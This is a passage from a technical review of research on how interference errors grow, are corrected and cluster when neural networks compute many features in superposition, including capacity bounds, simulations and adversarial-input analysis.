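They acknowledge that the draws are not fully independent, because all of them use the same assignment of neurons, but argue that different inputs share only a tiny part of the error when $z$ is much smaller than $T$. The bell-curve assumption may be less reliable. With six copies per neuron, an active circuit in the example receives only about 13 of the indirect leaks that make up its new error at each layer, and a sum of so few terms can have more extreme values than a bell curve predicts. More copies would produce more leaks, each of them smaller, but the rule that two circuits overlap only once limits how many copies can fit in the network.

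The worst-case estimate also limits how many circuits fit. If every circuit has to work on every input, the worst error must stay below the signal, which gives

$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{D^2}{z^2 c^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors. For the example this is 250,000 circuits, or about 25,000 once the logarithm is included, compared with the 1,000 that would fit without sharing. A circuit has about $c^2$ weights per layer and the large network has $D^2$, so the limit means that the circuits can't have more weights in total than the network that contains them. A network near this limit would have almost no margin left on its worst inputs.

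### When an input overwhelms the suppression

The slow-growth formula holds only if the error in every idle circuit is small enough for the flat part of the ReLU to absorb. The typical error of 0.045 makes this condition look easier to meet than it is, because it averages over all the idle circuits. On an ordinary input in the example, more than 90% of them share no neuron with an active circuit and have no overlap error. About 350 share a neuron with one active circuit and receive a leak of up to a sixth of its signal. Another six or seven share neurons with both active circuits, and if the two leaks have the same sign, the error can reach a third of the signal.

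In general, the largest overlap error in an idle circuit is $z/S$. A network that tolerates errors up to 0.4 would therefore be safe with two active circuits, but three could produce an error of 0.5. About a quarter of all sets of three active circuits would have an idle circuit that overlaps with all three. If the error exceeds the tolerance, the idle circuit's neurons switch on and pass noise to every circuit that shares them, which may push other idle circuits over their tolerance.

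This could cause rare failures, although that is an inference from the assumptions and Linsefors and Bushnaq do not prove it. A network could stay in the slow-growth regime on almost every input but move to the fast one on a few inputs that activate too many circuits or an unlucky combination of them. The failure rate would then be higher than the slow-growth formula predicts. According to the formulas, the errors that idle circuits pass to one another are multiplied at each layer by $\sqrt{zTc^2/D^2}$, which is 0.1 with two active circuits. The errors would start to sustain themselves roughly when this factor reached 1, which would happen if about 200 of the 5,000 circuits had their neurons switched on, whether correctly or by mistake.

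### A test with rotations

*Rotations in Superposition*, published in December 2025, tested the design by building such a network, with all the weights set by hand, and measuring its errors. Each circuit takes a two-dimensional arrow and turns it by a fixed angle at every layer, five times in all. The circuit also carries an on-indicator, a number that should be 1 if the circuit is active and 0 if it is idle, and turns its arrow only if the indicator is on.

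The indicator is needed because a plain rotation has no flat part to absorb small errors, so it passes them on at the same size. With the indicator, an idle circuit outputs zero even if its input is slightly wrong. The indicator passes through a step function made of two ReLUs, which removes any error below 0.25. A single ReLU would double the error in an active circuit's indicator at each layer.

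Building the network exposed two problems with the earlier theory. Linsefors and Bushnaq had assumed that the weights of different circuits are unrelated, but all rotation circuits have some weights in common, so their leaks could add up in the same direction. The new design separates the common part of the weights and balances it to cancel this effect. The theory also failed to require that an active circuit not amplify its own errors relative to its signal. If it amplified them by 20% per layer, for example, they would grow almost fortyfold in 20 layers even without new interference.

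The main experiment used a network of width 1,000 and 557 circuits of four neurons each, so the circuits had a little over twice as many neurons as the network. The experiment used six copies of every neuron. Each arrow had length 1, so an error of 1 is no better than always guessing the average position.

With one active circuit, the average error stayed below that level for the first four of the five rotations. With two or three, it did so for only the first three. The worst cases were considerably worse:

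| Active circuits | Rotations for which every circuit beat guessing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 |

The worst-case figures for two and three active circuits come from samples, so the true worst cases may be worse. The researchers tested 55,700 random pairs out of about 155,000 possible pairs, and 55,700 random triples out of about 29 million, so they covered at most about a third of the pairs and 0.2% of the triples. They chose a sample size at which the worst error had nearly stopped changing, but noted that it still fluctuated a little.

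The theory predicted the errors well while they were small. For later layers, it predicted that the mean squared error would grow linearly, as in the slow-growth formula, but the measured error grew faster. With one active circuit, the formula in *Rotations in Superposition* gives a mean squared error of about 0.03 after the fifth rotation. The measured value was at least 1, more than 30 times as large.

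The researchers attribute the difference to failed suppression, and their count of active neurons supports this. Once the errors became large enough, more neurons switched on than the active circuits could account for. These neurons let through more noise, which switched on further neurons. The researchers call this a "seizure" and think it starts in the on-indicators of idle circuits, then spreads to the rest of the network. According to the theory, the on-indicators of active circuits should have had no error. They had none in the early layers but became noisy once the seizure had developed.

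The numbers in the design help explain why two active circuits did so much worse than one. A single active circuit can change an idle circuit's indicator by at most a sixth, or 0.17, which the step function removes. Two can change it by a third, which is above the limit of 0.25. With 557 circuits, about ten idle circuits overlap with both members of a typical pair, so some indicators were probably over the limit from the first layer. A second active circuit also raises the error directly. The formula's predicted squared error after two rotations is about 19 times as large with two active circuits as with one, mostly because of the weights that all rotations share.

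This is direct evidence that the fast-growth regime exists and that a network can enter it partway through a calculation. But even the average circuit in this network failed by the fifth rotation, so the seizures were not rare events in an otherwise reliable system. The experiment does not show whether a network can work well on nearly all inputs and have seizures on a few.

### How much room is there in practice?

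With one active circuit, the capacity formula allows about 62,500 circuits in the test network, before logarithmic factors, but the researchers found it hard to fit even 500 without noise overwhelming the first few layers. In a comment on the results, one of them gave the rule of thumb that the theory works when $T(c/D)^2$ is below 0.004. For a network of width 1,000 with four-neuron circuits, that means fewer than 250 circuits, and 250 would fit without sharing any neurons.

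Wider networks should gain more from sharing. If the same rule holds at a width of 10,000, the limit is 25,000 circuits, ten times as many as would fit without sharing. The example with 5,000 circuits of ten neurons has a value of 0.005, slightly above the limit for that value, so its figures may understate how fast interference grows.

Other designs remove more of the noise. The constructions in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) apply a threshold between layers so that noise doesn't add up with depth. A network could also use whole layers for correction. Like von Neumann's voting, these correction layers would work for the on-indicators but not for arrows that can point in any direction.

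The formulas can't yet give an error rate for a real language model because nobody knows how many independent circuits it runs. *Rotations in Superposition* suggests there may be fewer than superposition theory has led people to expect. A model that has learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that Paris is the capital of France doesn't need two separate circuits, since both facts lead to the same answer and can use the same neurons. Looking up a fact may also take only a few steps, so errors would have fewer layers in which to build up.

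Very early results from GPT-2 Small are consistent with this. When one of the researchers tried to split the model's weights into independent pieces, he rarely found more pieces than neurons in a layer. He expects much wider models to have more circuits per neuron, but doubts that any come close to the theoretical limit. If he is right, $Tc/D$ may not be far above 1 in such models, and errors would grow slowly even where nothing suppresses them.

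## Can a network remove interference between layers, and what does that cost?

In Linsefors and Bushnaq's design, the flat part of the ReLU removes errors in inactive circuits but not in active ones. A network can also remove errors from active values if they are meant to take only a few distinct values, such as 0 and 1. The known designs differ mainly in how much width they need and how many features can be active at once.

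### How a threshold restores a value

Suppose a feature is either absent (0) or present (1), and interference has shifted its read slightly. Two ReLUs are enough to restore the clean value:

$$\text{step}(x) = 3\,\text{ReLU}\left(x - \tfrac{1}{3}\right) - 3\,\text{ReLU}\left(x - \tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

The output is 0 for any read below 1/3 and 1 for any read above 2/3, so 0.08 becomes exactly 0 and 0.93 becomes exactly 1. In between, the output rises three times as fast as the input.

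Reads in that middle range take more than one step to settle. If an absent feature has a read of 0.45, the first step reduces it to 0.35, the second to 0.05 and the third to 0. A read of 0.55 rises to 0.65, then 0.95 and finally 1. The margin is therefore 1/3 for a single step and 1/2 for many. With many steps, an error larger than the margin grows to full size, and the result looks the same as a correct value. Correction makes errors rarer, but it also removes the small deviations that might have given a warning.

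*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* shows that a threshold at 1/2 restores every feature at once if $k\mu + \nu < 1/2$, where $k$ is the number of active features, $\mu$ is the largest overlap between any two feature directions, and $\nu$ is the most that other noise can change each read. For a million random directions in 10,000 dimensions, the largest overlap is about 0.07, so even without other noise the condition guarantees recovery for only about seven active features. The condition is this strict because it covers the worst possible combination of features. In the earlier example, 100 features could be active because their overlaps had different signs and mostly cancelled.

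### Correcting many features with few neurons

Giving each feature its own pair of ReLUs would take $2m$ neurons, which defeats the purpose of superposition. Hänni and colleagues designed a correction layer in which features share neurons. It connects each feature to a random set of about $\sqrt{D/k}$ neurons and gives every connection a random sign, plus or minus. The layer then works in three steps:

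1. Each neuron adds up the reads of the features connected to it, with their signs. Without interference, the sum would be a whole number: 0 if none of these features is active, and 1 or −1 if exactly one is.
2. A staircase function rounds the sum to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. The staircase is flat within 1/3 of each whole number, so smaller errors disappear.
3. The next layer reads a feature by averaging the neurons connected to it, after undoing the signs.

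Reading and adding are both linear, so a single $D \times D$ matrix can do both, and the network doesn't have to store $m$ separate reads in between. The staircase takes eight ReLUs for each of the $D$ sums, a constant factor that the formulas below leave out.

Take a width of 10,000 with 15,000 features, four of them active. Each feature is connected to 50 neurons, and each neuron to 75 features. In general, a neuron is connected to $m/\sqrt{Dk}$ features. If each read has a typical error $\varepsilon$, the random signs make these errors partly cancel, and the neuron's sum has a typical error of

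$$\varepsilon \sqrt{\frac{m}{\sqrt{Dk}}}$$

This must stay well below 1/3. In the example it is about $8.7\,\varepsilon$, so a typical read error of 0.01 becomes 0.09 in the sum, and the rounding nearly always removes it.

The final reads are still not perfect, because features share neurons. Any two features have $1/k$ of a neuron in common on average, so the $k$ active features disturb about one of the neurons belonging to any other feature. Each read averages over $\sqrt{D/k}$ neurons, so one disturbed neuron leaves an error of about $\sqrt{k/D}$, or 0.02 in the example. Storing $k$ features in random directions causes an error of the same size. The correction layer therefore replaces the accumulated error with a new one of fixed size, so the error no longer depends on depth.

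Hänni and colleagues warn that the error could grow exponentially without correction. They prove that a network with a correction layer after each layer of AND operations can run circuits with a depth up to any fixed power of $m$. The network needs twice as many layers as the circuit.

Their proof draws the connections at random and shows that, for any given input, the chance that the network fails on it shrinks faster than any fixed power of $1/m$. If at most a fixed number $k$ of features can be active, there are only about $m^k$ possible inputs, so for large enough $m$ at least one choice of connections works on all of them. Superposition therefore doesn't make rare failures unavoidable. But the guarantee applies only when at most $k$ features are active at every stage of the calculation. It doesn't cover unusual inputs that activate more, and the hypothesis predicts failures on those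 inputs.

### How many features the correction layer allows

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* attributes to this design a capacity of about $D^{3/2}$ features and traces the figure to the error that the correction layer can tolerate. The formulas confirm this for small, fixed $k$. Correction can continue from layer to layer only if the error it leaves is smaller than the error it can accept. The theorem of Hänni and colleagues accepts errors up to about $D^{1/4}/(m^{1/2}k^{1/4})$, which is somewhat stricter than the estimate above. Requiring $\sqrt{k/D}$ to be smaller than this gives

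$$m \lesssim \left(\frac{D}{k}\right)^{3/2}$$

up to logarithmic factors.

The capacity of a complete circuit falls faster as the number of active features, $k$, increases. The AND layers leave a larger error, about $k/\sqrt{D}$, because $k$ active features can form about $k^2$ active pairs. The theorem for complete circuits requires a width $D$ of about $m^{2/3}k^2$ for $m$ features, so $m \approx D^{3/2}/k^3$. At a width of 10,000, this allows a million features if only one is active at a time, 125,000 with two, about 15,600 with four and 8,000 with five. With five active features, the guaranteed capacity is smaller than the number of neurons, so superposition has no guaranteed benefit. The proof also assumes that $k$ is below $D^{1/3}$, which is about 21 at this width.

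Even these numbers are optimistic, because they omit logarithmic factors and constants. In the example with four active features, an AND layer would leave a typical error of about 0.04. Each neuron in the correction layer would combine the errors of 75 features into an error of about 0.35, which is more than the rounding can remove. The $D^{3/2}$ scale describes how capacity grows in very wide networks, so we can't use it to calculate how many features a network of a particular size can keep free of interference.

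### Exact outputs and a limit on all designs

Another design removes the error completely and needs less width when the number of features is large. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Micah Adler and Nir Shavit construct a network that computes $m$ chosen ANDs with about $\sqrt{m}\,\log m$ neurons. Its outputs are exactly 0 or 1, so one such network can feed the next without passing on any error.

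The construction handles inputs differently depending on how many outputs they affect. When inputs affect few outputs, which Adler and Shavit think is the usual case in practice, it gives each output a channel, a set of neurons that overlaps with the sets of other outputs. It sends the relevant inputs to that channel and combines them there. Inputs that affect many outputs would cause too much interference this way, so the construction uses two other methods for them. Adler and other colleagues later found that small networks trained in the ordinary way also develop such channels, which makes it more plausible that learned networks use this part of the design.

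The overhead is again low only when few features are active. For a larger number of active features $k$, it rises by a further factor of about $k\,2^k \log m$. Without the logarithm, this factor is 8 for two active features and 10,240 for ten.

Adler and Shavit also prove that no design can do much better. The argument is simplest for a network that never makes a mistake. Different sets of ANDs require different weights, so there must be at least as many possible weight settings as sets of ANDs. With a million input features, there are about $5 \times 10^{11}$ possible pairs, so choosing one pair takes about 39 bits, and specifying a million outputs takes about 39 million bits. If each weight has 16 bits, the network needs at least 2.4 million weights, enough to fill a square matrix about 1,560 wide.

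In general, a network that computes $m$ features needs at least about $m \log m$ bits in its weights. If each weight has a fixed number of bits, the network also needs at least about $\sqrt{m \log m}$ neurons, so a network of width $D$ can compute at most about $D^2/\log D$ features.

The bound remains of the same order if the network is allowed to give wrong answers on a fraction of inputs. Together with the exact construction, this means that when few features are active, a network with perfect outputs needs to be at most about $\sqrt{\log m}$ times as wide as one that makes errors, ignoring constant factors. A very wide network would gain little capacity by tolerating interference errors, though training might still produce a design that tolerates them.

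### Avoiding interference with one active circuit

If only one circuit is active at a time, a network can prevent interference entirely. One design splits a layer of width $D$ into blocks of $c$ neurons and identifies each circuit by a pair of blocks, $i$ and $j$. The input arrives in block $i$, together with labels for both blocks. At the next layer, the label for $j$ applies a large negative constant to every other block, so their ReLUs output exactly zero and only block $j$ responds. The following layer does the same in reverse to return the result to block $i$, and the calculation alternates between the two blocks until it is finished.

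The weights that connect block $i$ to block $j$ belong to that circuit alone. There are $D/c$ blocks and therefore $(D/c)^2$ pairs, so the network can hold

$$T = \frac{D^2}{c^2}$$

circuits with no error. For a width of 10,000 and circuits of ten neurons, this is a million circuits, compared with 1,000 if each had its own neurons. The labels add about 1,010 neurons per layer, and loading and unloading the data takes two extra layers. The design's author tested a slightly wider version with 16,384 circuits of eight neurons in a layer of width 1,024, plus 256 neurons for the labels. The test covered only one layer, but the output has the same format as the input, so further layers should work in the same way.

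The design fails if a second circuit becomes active. Suppose one circuit uses blocks 1 and 2 and another uses blocks 3 and 4. Blocks 2 and 4 must then both be switched on, and each receives data from blocks 1 and 3. The weights from block 1 to block 4 belong to a third circuit that should be idle, but they now process real data and add the result to block 4 at full strength. The author accepts that the construction doesn't directly extend to several active circuits. The construction also assumes that the labels specifying which circuit to run are already supplied, and working those out may be a large part of a language model's task.

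The author prefers exact designs because noise in intermediate layers is hard to control. Neural networks can strongly amplify small differences. The Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function can increase the distance between two inputs. If each layer's constant is 3, a difference could grow by a factor of about 59,000 in ten layers. Bounds that allow for this growth contain such large constants that they may give no useful numbers for a network of realistic size.

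The objection is a valid criticism of proofs that leave out constants. In the example above, the $D^{3/2}$ formula allowed about 15,600 features at a width where correction would already fail. The rotation experiment also supports the objection, since its errors were far larger than the formula predicted.

But errors can shrink even when the Lipschitz constant is large. The step function at the start of this section has a Lipschitz constant of 3, yet ten such steps in a row remove almost every error below 1/2. Amplification is dangerous for values near a threshold and for values that no threshold restores. The author suggests looking instead for designs that work perfectly with some probability and otherwise fail completely. Such designs are easier to analyse, but their failures would come without warning, which is a disadvantage when testing for rare errors.

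### How much room old values take up

Thresholds prevent layers from passing on errors, but stored values still interfere with every new read. In a transformer, each result stays in the residual stream until a later layer deletes it, so the number of active directions can rise with depth even if every value is correct.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, calculate a width that is enough to keep such a network reliable. In their model, every gate reads a few earlier values from a shared stream, applies a threshold and outputs exactly 0 or 1. If the output is 1, the gate adds a new random direction to the stream. Let $Q$ be the total number of reads, $k_{\max}$ the largest number of directions active in the stream before any read, and $\tau$ the smallest margin, measured for a reading direction of length 1. All gates are then correct with probability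 at least about $1 - Q^{-\delta}$ if

$$D \geq (1 + \delta)\,\frac{2\,k_{\max} \log Q}{\tau^2}$$

where $\delta$ is any fixed positive number and sets how much spare width the network has. The formula covers only the width of the stream. Each gate also has its own neuron, so the model doesn't save neurons as the designs above do.

For a gate that computes the AND of two features, $\tau$ is about 0.35. With a million reads, the formula then gives about 220 dimensions per active direction, not counting the spare width. If the input activates 100 features and every layer adds another 100 active results, layer 50 reads a stream with 5,000 active directions, and the required width is about 1.1 million. If the network deletes old results so that no more than 200 directions are ever active, a width of 44,000 is enough. Adding another 50% of width would reduce the chance of any error to about one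 in 1,000. The number of reads also grows with depth, but this matters much less because the formula uses only its logarithm.

A single layer can also fill the stream if it stores too many results. With 20 active features, there are 190 active pairs. If a network with 10,000 features stored the AND of every pair, it would need a width of about 5,700 to compute the results, according to the write-budget formula. Reading them back would take a width of about 27,000, according to another formula from Li and colleagues. A network can save much of this width by storing only the combinations that later layers use.

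The proof of the write budget compares the real network with an imaginary one in which every stored value is correct. In the imaginary network, the interference on each read follows a bell curve with a variance of at most $k_{\max}/D$. If the width satisfies the formula, the chance that interference exceeds the margin on a given read is at most about $Q^{-(1+\delta)}$. The chance that this happens on at least one of the $Q$ reads is no more than the sum of the separate chances (the union bound), so it is at most about $Q^{-\delta}$.

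The last step of the proof is to show that the real network behaves like the imaginary one. The first gates read only the input, so if none of their reads fails, they store correct values. The next gates then read exactly what they would have read in the imaginary network, and the same reasoning applies layer by layer. The proof doesn't need to track errors through later layers, because a single failed read counts as a failure of the whole run.

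The union bound holds even if failures are related, but it can overstate the risk when many reads fail together. Li and colleagues show for a single layer that this can substantially change the required width. The write budget is therefore sufficient but may be larger than necessary, and a narrower network won't necessarily fail.

The result also can't be applied directly to a trained language model. The proof requires that every result gets a new, independent random direction and that the input is chosen without regard to those directions. Training adjusts directions to the data, may use one direction for several purposes, and produces features that tend to be active together. The theorem also assumes the network deletes old values exactly and on a fixed schedule, whereas a trained layer might delete them only partly or only on some inputs. Li and colleagues list learned correlations, reused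 directions and error correction among the cases that need further analysis.

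## Do interference errors strike separately, or many at once on a few inputs?

Interference errors tend to occur together. One bad read can affect every operation that uses it, so a few inputs may have many errors while most have none. The strongest evidence is mathematical and concerns a single layer with random feature directions. It shows how errors would be distributed if interference exceeded the margin on some inputs, as the hypothesis requires, but it doesn't show that this happens in trained language models.

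### How one bad read makes many gates fail

In von Neumann's noisy circuits, each gate fails independently of the others. If a circuit with a very large number of gates averages 0.27 faults per run, about 76% of runs have no fault, 21% have one and 3% have more.

Gates in a superposed layer share reads, so they are not independent. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li and colleagues analyse a layer that stores $m$ features in random directions and computes the AND of every pair, a task Hänni and colleagues had also studied. Each gate adds the reads of its two features and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold, such as 1.5. With a million features, the layer has about 500 billion gates but only a million reads, and each read goes into almost a million gates.

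In a layer with a width of 27,500 and 100 active features, the typical error of a read is 0.06. Nearly all wrong outputs come from the 100 million gates with exactly one active feature. The two reads of such a gate should sum to 1, and the threshold is 1.5, so the gate fails if the errors in its reads add up to more than 0.5. Only 4,950 gates have two active features, which is too few to cause many errors. Far more gates have no active feature, but their reads should sum to 0, so their errors would have to add up to more than 1.5.

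On a typical input, the largest error is about 0.15 in an active read and about 0.29 in an inactive read. These add up to 0.44, which is too small to make any gate fail. But on roughly one input in 30,000, some active feature reads 1.3 instead of 1. Every gate that combines it with an inactive feature reading above 0.2 then gives the wrong output. About 450 inactive features read above 0.2 on any input, usually harmlessly, so about 450 gates fail together.

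Li and colleagues' formulas imply that this layer makes about 0.27 errors per input on average. If the errors were independent, 24% of inputs would have at least one. In fact only about 5% do, and those average about five errors each. Sharing therefore concentrates the errors on fewer inputs.

The effect depends on how many gates share each read. If every feature belongs to only one gate, the errors behave much like independent faults. Li and colleagues also solved an intermediate case in which each active feature has its own set of inactive partners. In that case, sharing starts to reduce the width needed for reliability once each active feature has more partners than there are active features (100 in this example). Nobody knows how many operations in a language model read a typical feature.

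### Two standards of reliability

Because errors occur together, a layer can be called reliable in two different senses. The first standard requires the expected number of wrong outputs to approach zero as the layer gets larger, and the second requires the probability that every output is correct to approach one. A layer that meets the first standard also meets the second, because the chance of at least one error can't be greater than the expected number of errors. The reverse is false, since a tiny share of inputs with very many errors can keep the average from approaching zero.

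The "ball" and "box" in the paper's title describe this difference as shapes on a graph. The graph has one point for each of the 100 million gates with one active feature, with the error in the active read on the horizontal axis and the error in the inactive read on the vertical axis. If every gate had its own independent errors, the points would fill a disc, and the gates closest to failing would have two errors of about 0.25, the likeliest way to reach a total of 0.5. But the layer has only 100 active reads, and any of them is off by 0.25 on only about one input in 600. So on most inputs the points fill a rectangle, whose sides depend on the largest active error and the largest inactive error. The expected number of errors depends on the disc, while the chance of having none depends on the rectangle.

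The rectangle leads directly to a formula for the required width. The largest of $k$ active errors is about $\lambda_1 = \sqrt{2\log k}$ standard deviations, and the largest of the $m-k$ inactive errors is about $\lambda_0 = \sqrt{2\log(m-k)}$. One standard deviation is $\sqrt{k/D}$. With a threshold of 1.5, all gates with one active feature are correct if

$$(\lambda_1 + \lambda_0)\sqrt{\frac{k}{D}} < \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad D > 4k(\lambda_1 + \lambda_0)^2$$

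A higher threshold works better. About 100 million sums have to stay below it and only 4,950 have to stay above it, so the larger group needs more of the margin. In the example, the best threshold for getting every output right is about 1.58. The four required widths are:

| Threshold | Standard | Required width | With $k = 100$ and $m = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Expected number of errors vanishes | $8k(\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_0^2)$ | 29,500 |
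| 1.5 | Every output is probably correct | $4k(\lambda_1 + \lambda_0)^2$ | 27,500 |
| Best | Expected number of errors vanishes | $2k\left(\sqrt{2}\lambda_1 + \sqrt{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_0^2}\right)^2$ | 21,500 |
| Best | Every output is probably correct | $k(3\lambda_1 + \lambda_0)^2$ | 20,600 |

Which standard is used makes little difference at this size. The stricter one requires 7% more width with a threshold of 1.5 and 4% more with the best threshold. Moving the threshold matters more, reducing the required width by about a quarter.

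The gap becomes large only when $\log m$ is much greater than $\log k$. The four widths then approach 16, 8, 4 and 2 times $k\log m$, so the stricter standard requires twice the width. These limits are inaccurate for the example, where they would give widths of 22,100, 11,100, 5,500 and 2,800.

Real layers would also need more width than the table shows, because the residual stream carries features that these gates don't read. If the 100 active features were only a quarter of the active features in the stream, and the rest had independent random directions, all four widths would be four times as large.

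### When the average is misleading

Li and colleagues tested their formulas with simulations. Each trial used a new random set of feature directions, called a code, and a new random input. The program generated only the largest and smallest inactive reads, which are enough to determine whether any gate fails. It therefore didn't have to construct the code and could simulate layers of any size. The researchers calculated the true average number of errors separately, by numerical integration.

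One set of trials had 1,024 active features out of about 1.1 trillion ($1{,}024^4$) and used an adjusted threshold. There were 4,096 trials at each width:

| Width | Trials with no errors | Average errors estimated from the trials | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 273,000 | 15% | 312 | 427 |
| 328,000 | 83% | 10.5 | 6.7 |
| 369,000 | 97% | 0.063 | 0.33 |
| 410,000 | 99.8% | 0.0027 | 0.018 |

The formula in the last row of the earlier table gives a width of about 355,000 for this case. In the simulations, reliability increases gradually around that width. The simulations also confirm how much the threshold matters. At a width of 369,000, the layer was free of errors in 3,984 of the 4,096 trials when the threshold was about 1.6, but in only 2 when it was 1.5.

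At the same width, the estimated average of 0.063 was about a fifth of the true value. The standard error of 0.011 was also far too small, since the true value was 24 standard errors away. Much of the average comes from very rare trials with many errors. If a sample contains too few of them, both the estimate and its standard error come out too low.

The most extreme simulation had $1{,}024^{64}$ features and a threshold of 1.5. All 4,096 trials were free of errors, yet the true average was about $2.8 \times 10^{19}$ errors per trial. Li and colleagues call such sizes a "mathematical stress test". No real network could be this large, so the result doesn't show how often real models fail, but it proves that an error-free sample can't by itself put a limit on the average number of errors.

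An average can also make a layer look much more reliable than it is. At a width of 273,000, 85% of trials had at least one wrong output. But the layer computes about $6 \times 10^{23}$ ANDs, so the expected share of wrong outputs was only $7 \times 10^{-22}$. Almost all of these ANDs involve two inactive features, which makes them very easy to get right. Li and colleagues prove that the share of wrong outputs approaches zero whenever the width grows faster than the number of active features, however many features the layer stores. A network's internal operations can therefore be almost perfectly accurate on average even if most inputs cause errors. Those errors might be harmless if later layers don't use the wrong outputs.

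### Inputs chosen to exploit interference

The calculations so far assume that the input is unrelated to the code. Someone who knows the feature directions can choose an input that causes much more interference. Suppose one of the two features that a gate reads is active in the layer with a width of 27,500, so the gate's sum should be 1. Activating another feature at random typically changes the sum by about 0.009, up or down, and many such changes mostly cancel. But the features that raise the sum most add nearly 0.04 each, so about 14 of them can push it past 1.5. Activating the 99 features that raise it most would bring it to more than 4.

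This difference changes how the required width depends on $k$. On a random input, the largest error over all reads is about $\sqrt{k\log m/D}$, ignoring constants, so keeping it below a fixed margin takes a width of order $k\log m$. On a chosen input, the errors all have the same sign and each can reach about $\sqrt{\log m/D}$. Their sum is then about $k\sqrt{\log m/D}$, and the required width is of order $k^2\log m$. In the example, protecting just one gate against the worst 99 features would take a width of about 1.2 million.

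Li and colleagues prove that, with a threshold of 1.5 and $\log m$ much larger than $\log k$, a width of order $k^2\log m$ is both necessary and sufficient for the layer to be correct on every input. Two other papers show a similar gap for the simpler task of reading single features. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) derives a sufficient width for any set of active features chosen without regard to the code. With 100 active features out of a million and no other noise, a width of about 15,300 is enough to read all the features to within 0.5 with 99% probability. The construction in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) needs a width of about 2.6 million to guarantee the same accuracy on every possible input. It does so by making every overlap smaller than $0.5/k$, as the worst-case condition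 for a threshold at 1/2 requires.

A better code wouldn't help much, because Garg and colleagues prove that every linear method of storing and reading features needs a width of at least about $k^2\log(m/k)/\log k$ to work on every input. If the width is too small, every large group of features contains a pair with a substantial overlap so, by a counting argument, some feature overlaps substantially with at least $2k$ others. Each overlap is positive or negative, so at least $k$ of them have the same sign, and an input that activates those $k$ features produces too large an error. The bound still holds if the network reads features through a neuron with a threshold.

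In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) ask how many of $m$ features can be active at once in a network of width $D$. Leaving out constants, a good code works on almost all random inputs with up to $D/\log m$ active features. But even a code that spreads its directions as evenly as possible works on every input only up to about $\sqrt{D}$ active features. For a width of 10,000 and a million features, these limits are about 700 and 100.

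Some theoretical designs guarantee correct results on every input with at most $k$ active features while using few neurons. Shi and colleagues note that such a guarantee can hide very large factors. In one result for computing the AND of every pair of features, the number of neurons grows only with the eighth power of $\log m$, where $m$ is the number of features. For a million features, that factor alone is about 25 billion if the logarithm has base 2.

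### Do real inputs behave like random ones?

Experiments on trained networks show that searches for damaging inputs exploit interference. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks to compress evidence about several classes into fewer dimensions and then choose the class with the most evidence. They used the feature directions to calculate which small change to an input should be most damaging. A standard attack program found changes in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of at least 0.92 (unrelated directions score about 0). Attacks designed for one network caused errors in another in 5% to 98% of cases, more often when the two networks arranged their features more similarly.

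Attacks on image classifiers that had a narrow layer before the output showed the structure this theory predicts. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, although other causes can too. In their account, an attacker can create combinations of features that never occur in natural data.

According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), attackers may also be able to slightly activate many interfering features at once to overcome the negative constants that suppress small errors, and then exploit interference again in the next layer.

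The hypothesis about rare failures concerns ordinary inputs, which are neither random nor designed to cause errors, so the width they require could lie anywhere between the two estimates. Features in text occur in related groups, and training can adapt to this. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which may have similar directions because they often occur together, so that their interference helps the network recognise both. With an unusual combination such as "Christmas in July", the network has to separate the features without this help. If trained networks arrange many features in this way, interference would be mostly harmless on common combinations and more damaging on rare ones. None of these papers measures how often this causes errors in a language model.

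Even for random inputs, the results are hard to verify when failures are very rare. Vompa compared a bell-curve estimate of the failure rate with simulations of up to 4,096 features, and the two agreed well as failures became rarer. But with 40,000 trials per setting, the comparison could only check rates down to about 0.25%. For much rarer failures, the estimate depends on the assumption that the code is random.

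### From one layer to several

Li and colleagues' results apply to a single, untrained layer whose feature directions are random and independent of the input. Some of the results extend to other random codes. For example, the formula for how quickly a single gate's failure rate falls with width stays the same to first order if every coordinate of a direction has the same size and a random sign. But the proof that every output is probably correct uses properties specific to the bell curve, and nobody has extended it to other random codes or to codes that a network has learned.

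Extending it to a second layer is also an open problem. With 100 active features, the first layer produces 4,950 correct outputs of 1. If one active feature reads 1.3, the layer also produces about 450 false outputs, all involving that feature. The second layer would therefore receive a group of related errors, which might partly cancel or might add up. The write-budget theorem avoids this question by using the union bound. A sharper result would have to track how errors from the same read affect one another in later layers.

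## Do trained language models damp small internal errors or amplify them?

On the inputs researchers have tested, trained language models mostly damp small internal errors or pass them on at about the same relative size. They amplify some errors, especially when an activation lies near the boundary between two different outputs. These findings are limited evidence about whether interference grows with depth, because most of them concern errors that researchers added on purpose rather than interference itself, and the samples are too small to show what happens on rare inputs.

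### Do trained networks compute in superposition at all?

Linsefors and Bushnaq's growth formulas apply to networks that compute in superposition, but it is uncertain whether ordinary training produces such networks, even very small ones. In one much-discussed test, a network with 50 neurons appeared to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. Its error was lower than if it had computed 50 of them perfectly and ignored the other 50.

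Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to the design of the task. A connection that carried the inputs past the neurons also mixed them slightly, so the target for input $i$ was effectively

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \sum_j M_{ij}\, x_j$$

where the numbers $M_{ij}$ describe the mixing. The network reduced its error by imitating the mixing term, not by computing extra ReLUs. Its advantage grew with the size of the mixing term, up to a limit, and vanished when the researchers removed the term. A network trained with the mixing also lost its advantage immediately when they continued its training on the clean task.

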